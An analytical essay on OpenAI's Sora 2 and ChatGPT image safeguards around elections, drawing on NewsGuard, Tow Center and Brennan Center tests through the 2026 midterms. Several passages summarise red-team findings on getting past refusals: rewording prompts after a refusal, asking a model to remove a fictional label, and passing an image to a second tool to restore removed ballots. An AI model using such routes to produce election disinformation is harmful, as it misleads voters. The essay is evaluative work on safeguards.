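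Sora 2 could produce synchronized speech and sound, and its physics was more accurate. OpenAI offered it on the web and in an iPhone app with a social feed, where people could post videos, comment and send messages. Because OpenAI was distributing videos as well as generating them, it had to moderate both what people requested and what they watched. The company initially limited access by invitation, but the app reached a million downloads in five days.

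The main safeguard was requiring consent to use a person's likeness. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users could record their own face and voice, decide who else could put them in videos, and withdraw permission later. They could see every video they appeared in, including other people's drafts. OpenAI said it took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not opted in. At launch, it also refused all video uploads and any uploaded image showing a photorealistic person.

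An outside test in the first days suggests that the block on public figures worked fairly well. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six AI generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other well-known people at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reported that Sora showed a person only if the tester tagged a likeness that the person had shared. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, allowed all fifteen. OpenAI was less strict about still images than about video, as ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York.

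OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is only six pages long. In it, OpenAI says that internal red teamers identified new risks and that external testers from its Red Team Network also tested the model and its safeguards. It does not say how many people took part or how long they worked. For the first Sora, OpenAI had reported months of outside testing. It may have tested Sora 2 for just as long, but it gave readers less information to check this.

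The card doesn't mention the filter for deceptive election content that OpenAI built for the first Sora. The nearest category is "violative political persuasion", which OpenAI did not define. In tests, the system that scans finished videos blocked 95.52% of the violating samples in that category and correctly allowed 98.67% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 1,000 of a million videos broke the rule, the system would miss about 45 of them and wrongly block about 13,300 others. OpenAI's checks on prompts might have stopped some of the 45 earlier. The scores are not comparable with those of the 2024 election filter, which covered a different kind of content at an earlier stage.

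OpenAI later relaxed some of the launch restrictions. According to *Creating with Sora safely*, the company's updated account of the safeguards, users could animate images of real people, and "many" videos carried a visible watermark, whereas all of them had at launch.

### NewsGuard's test

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tested Sora 2 two weeks after its release. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora*, report that two analysts took the 20 most recent false claims in the company's database, which had all spread between 24 September and 10 October. They left out six that centred on named public officials, because OpenAI said Sora would refuse to depict such people. The analysts typed each claim into Sora as a plain statement. If Sora refused, they tried up to two other wordings.

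Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims (80%), 11 of them on the first attempt. Most looked like news broadcasts, with an anchor reading the falsehood. Sora made videos for all five claims that came from Russian influence operations. Three of these alleged fraud in Moldova's September election: officials tearing up ballots, people voting twice, and ballot stuffing. Sora took less than five minutes to make each video. It refused four claims, two of them about medicine, and Rubinson and Chomnalez could not tell why it rejected those and accepted the others.

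The 80% figure comes from only 20 claims, so chance alone could put the underlying rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, even if the claims were a random sample, which they were not. NewsGuard also excluded named officials, for whom Sora's safeguards were strongest. The first-attempt rate of 55% better reflects what a casual user would have encountered, because the analysts got the other five videos by rewording their prompts. NewsGuard didn't run the same claims through rival video generators or measure whether viewers believed the results. In its earlier test of image generators, DALL·E had produced only 2 of 20 false images, but that test used different claims and involved still images instead of video.

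Some of the 16 videos would also have been hard for any filter to stop. A request for a video of a spokesperson announcing the end of a sponsorship deal looks harmless unless the system has information showing that no such announcement took place. OpenAI had made the same point about context in 2024.

That defence doesn't cover the Moldovan videos, because they show election fraud, which OpenAI designed its 2024 filter to catch. The filter missed 1.77% of deceptive requests in OpenAI's own set of test prompts. If it had performed as well here and each attempt were independent, the chance of getting all three videos within three tries each would have been about 1 in 7,000. Attempts by the same analysts are not independent, so the real chance was higher, but not by enough for luck to explain the result. Either OpenAI no longer used the filter in the same form, or it worked much less well on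 claims written by real propagandists than on synthetic ones.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told NewsGuard that the company's policies prohibit misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that "we take action when we detect misuse". Felix also pointed to watermarks, metadata and internal search tools that can trace a video back to Sora, but did not address NewsGuard's question about removing the watermark. NewsGuard and the detection company Reality Defender both found that people could get around some of the safeguards.

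### The arguments over releasing it

In a letter dated 10 November 2025, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked Altman to withdraw Sora 2. The letter, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), called the release rushed and accused OpenAI of disregarding product safety and people's rights over their own likeness. Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), reporting on the letter for the Associated Press in *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*, wrote that "humanity's shared reality" was at stake. CyberScoop directly compared the situation with 2024, reporting that a year after the first Sora's delay, critics were warning that their fears about the technology had come true.

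Altman's case for release was a stronger version of what he had told Brookings. In *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*, he conceded that society would have trouble with video of this quality, and said that technology and society had to evolve together. The only way he knew to reduce the harm was "to get the world to experience it". On this view, delay also does harm, because people who have never seen a good fake are easier to fool. An off-year release would then be better than one shortly before the midterms, since voters would have thirteen months to get used to the technology.

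OpenAI's defenders could add that the harm in 2024 was small. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* drew on a review of evidence from that year's elections and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results. However good a video is, it is difficult to reach the right audience and to persuade large numbers of people. OpenAI's restraint would also have had a limited effect, because Meta's AI tools refused only one of the Tow Center's fifteen public figures and Grok refused none.

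These are reasonable arguments, but the evidence from 2024 came from weaker tools. Voters that year had not faced a free app that made ten-second news reports with a talking anchor. Mass persuasion would still be difficult with better video, but convincing fakes would be cheaper to make.

The early evidence on adaptation was not encouraging either. NewsGuard found three Sora videos, purporting to show police detaining and pepper-spraying Antifa protesters, that drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok in early October. Many users appeared to believe the videos even though they still carried the Sora watermark. A few weeks is a short time to judge how a society learns, and viewers may since have come to recognise the mark. But adaptation can also go wrong. Before the midterms, Josephine Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts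 worried voters would start to doubt real footage as well as fall for fakes.

### Sora's closure and the rules for 2026

OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, six months before the midterms. The notice on its Sora pages gives the date but no reason, and the company's 2026 election policy doesn't mention Sora. The app was gone by the height of the campaign, but that doesn't show that OpenAI closed it as an election precaution.

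The policy, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), was narrower than the 2024 ban on campaigning applications. It prohibited "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but explicitly allowed campaigns to use OpenAI's tools for planning, internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. In an update on 20 October, two weeks before the vote, OpenAI specified that the ban included images and video. The policy did not define "scaled", so it is unclear whether one attack video shown to millions would break the rule. OpenAI also refused to carry political advertising on its own platform.

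OpenAI did more on provenance than it had in 2024. It began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, to images from ChatGPT and its developer interface. Unlike C2PA metadata, the watermark can survive a screenshot. The company also previewed a website where anyone can check an image for either signal, but it had kept its video-tracing tools internal for both Sora 2 and the first Sora.

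The October update contained the most specific election safeguard OpenAI has announced for generated media. When someone asks for an image that depicts election interference or may discourage voting, ChatGPT now draws a cartoon instead of a photorealistic scene. OpenAI therefore does not have to guess whether the user means to deceive, which was the difficulty with Parmy Olson's polling-place queues. A satirist or a teacher can still use a cartoon of a long queue, but few people would mistake it for evidence. The method relies on recognising the subject of the request, and OpenAI announced it only for images.

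### Tests of ChatGPT's election images

The Brennan Center tested AI systems between February and August 2026 and repeated its image tests in October. Its researchers first posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. All six chatbots they tried, including ChatGPT, consistently declined to endorse the false claims. However, half of all the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, a result Hendrix read out while interviewing Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

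The chatbots resisted requests for fake pictures much less. In the spring, all six image generators produced false election material, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). ChatGPT did so inconsistently. Its slower, more deliberate version would not make a realistic Homeland Security memo about election fraud without a label marking it as fictional, but the faster version removed the label when the researchers asked.

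By October OpenAI had closed that gap. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the faster version now drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused. ChatGPT "consistently" answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, whereas in the spring it had "occasionally" made realistic fakes. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one of the six companies had made real safety improvements and two others had become more permissive. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, and Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures.

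These results are good evidence that the new rule worked on the prompts the Brennan Center used. A determined user might still get around it with a second tool. When Runway replaced the ballots in a fake tampering scene with ordinary mail, the researchers uploaded the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. Someone could try the same with a cartoon from ChatGPT, although Ahmed did not report testing this.

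A week before the vote, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported a much worse result for OpenAI, whose new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The two findings are compatible because the Brennan Center asked for scenes and documents of election fraud, while NewsGuard asked for images of candidates.

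Together they reverse the pattern of 2024. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test that March, ChatGPT Plus was far better at protecting candidates than at preventing fake voting scenes. The testers and prompts have changed since, so the results can't be compared closely, but a change of policy helps explain the reversal. CJR reported that OpenAI loosened its rules on images in early 2025, when it ended its general refusal to depict public figures and let those who objected opt out through a form. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, argued that employees of AI companies should not decide what other people may create. OpenAI's protection against fake scenes of fraud improved after it had given up much of its protection for candidates.

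### AI media in the midterm campaign

Campaigns used synthetic media far more openly in 2026 than in 2024. In mid-October, Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported, citing the Wesleyan Media Project, that more than 220 ads in the election cycle had used AI-generated material, most without telling voters. Chris Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) said Republican campaigns were behind the vast majority of the ads, which put Democratic opponents in invented situations. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) described ads with defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game containing a "Death to America" card.

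These figures cover AI ads made with any company's tools, so they are weak evidence about OpenAI. Sora was no longer available, and a campaign that mass-produced such ads with OpenAI's other tools would have broken the company's rules. In 2024 people had mainly worried about anonymous fakes, but candidates and political groups often paid for these deceptive ads.

Spending is also a poor measure of effect. By 26 October NewsGuard had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms, but EconoTimes noted that the count did not establish that AI had generated all of them. In a 27 October column titled "The AI election that wasn't", the journalist Casey Newton argued that voters were concerned with other things for now. On election day, Newton reported in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (2026) that the leading AI companies had set up special teams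 for the vote, and he asked whether this "old playbook" was working.

Norden told Hendrix in August that, as far as he could tell, the website of the 2024 Munich accord, which contained the companies' joint promises, had disappeared. He also said he knew of no recent reporting on how the signatories were keeping to the accord. It was written for the 2024 elections, so the signatories broke no promise by letting it lapse. OpenAI continued to publish reports on the influence operations it disrupted. In October 2026 it described one that did not involve video, in which Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories, some of which legitimate outlets published.
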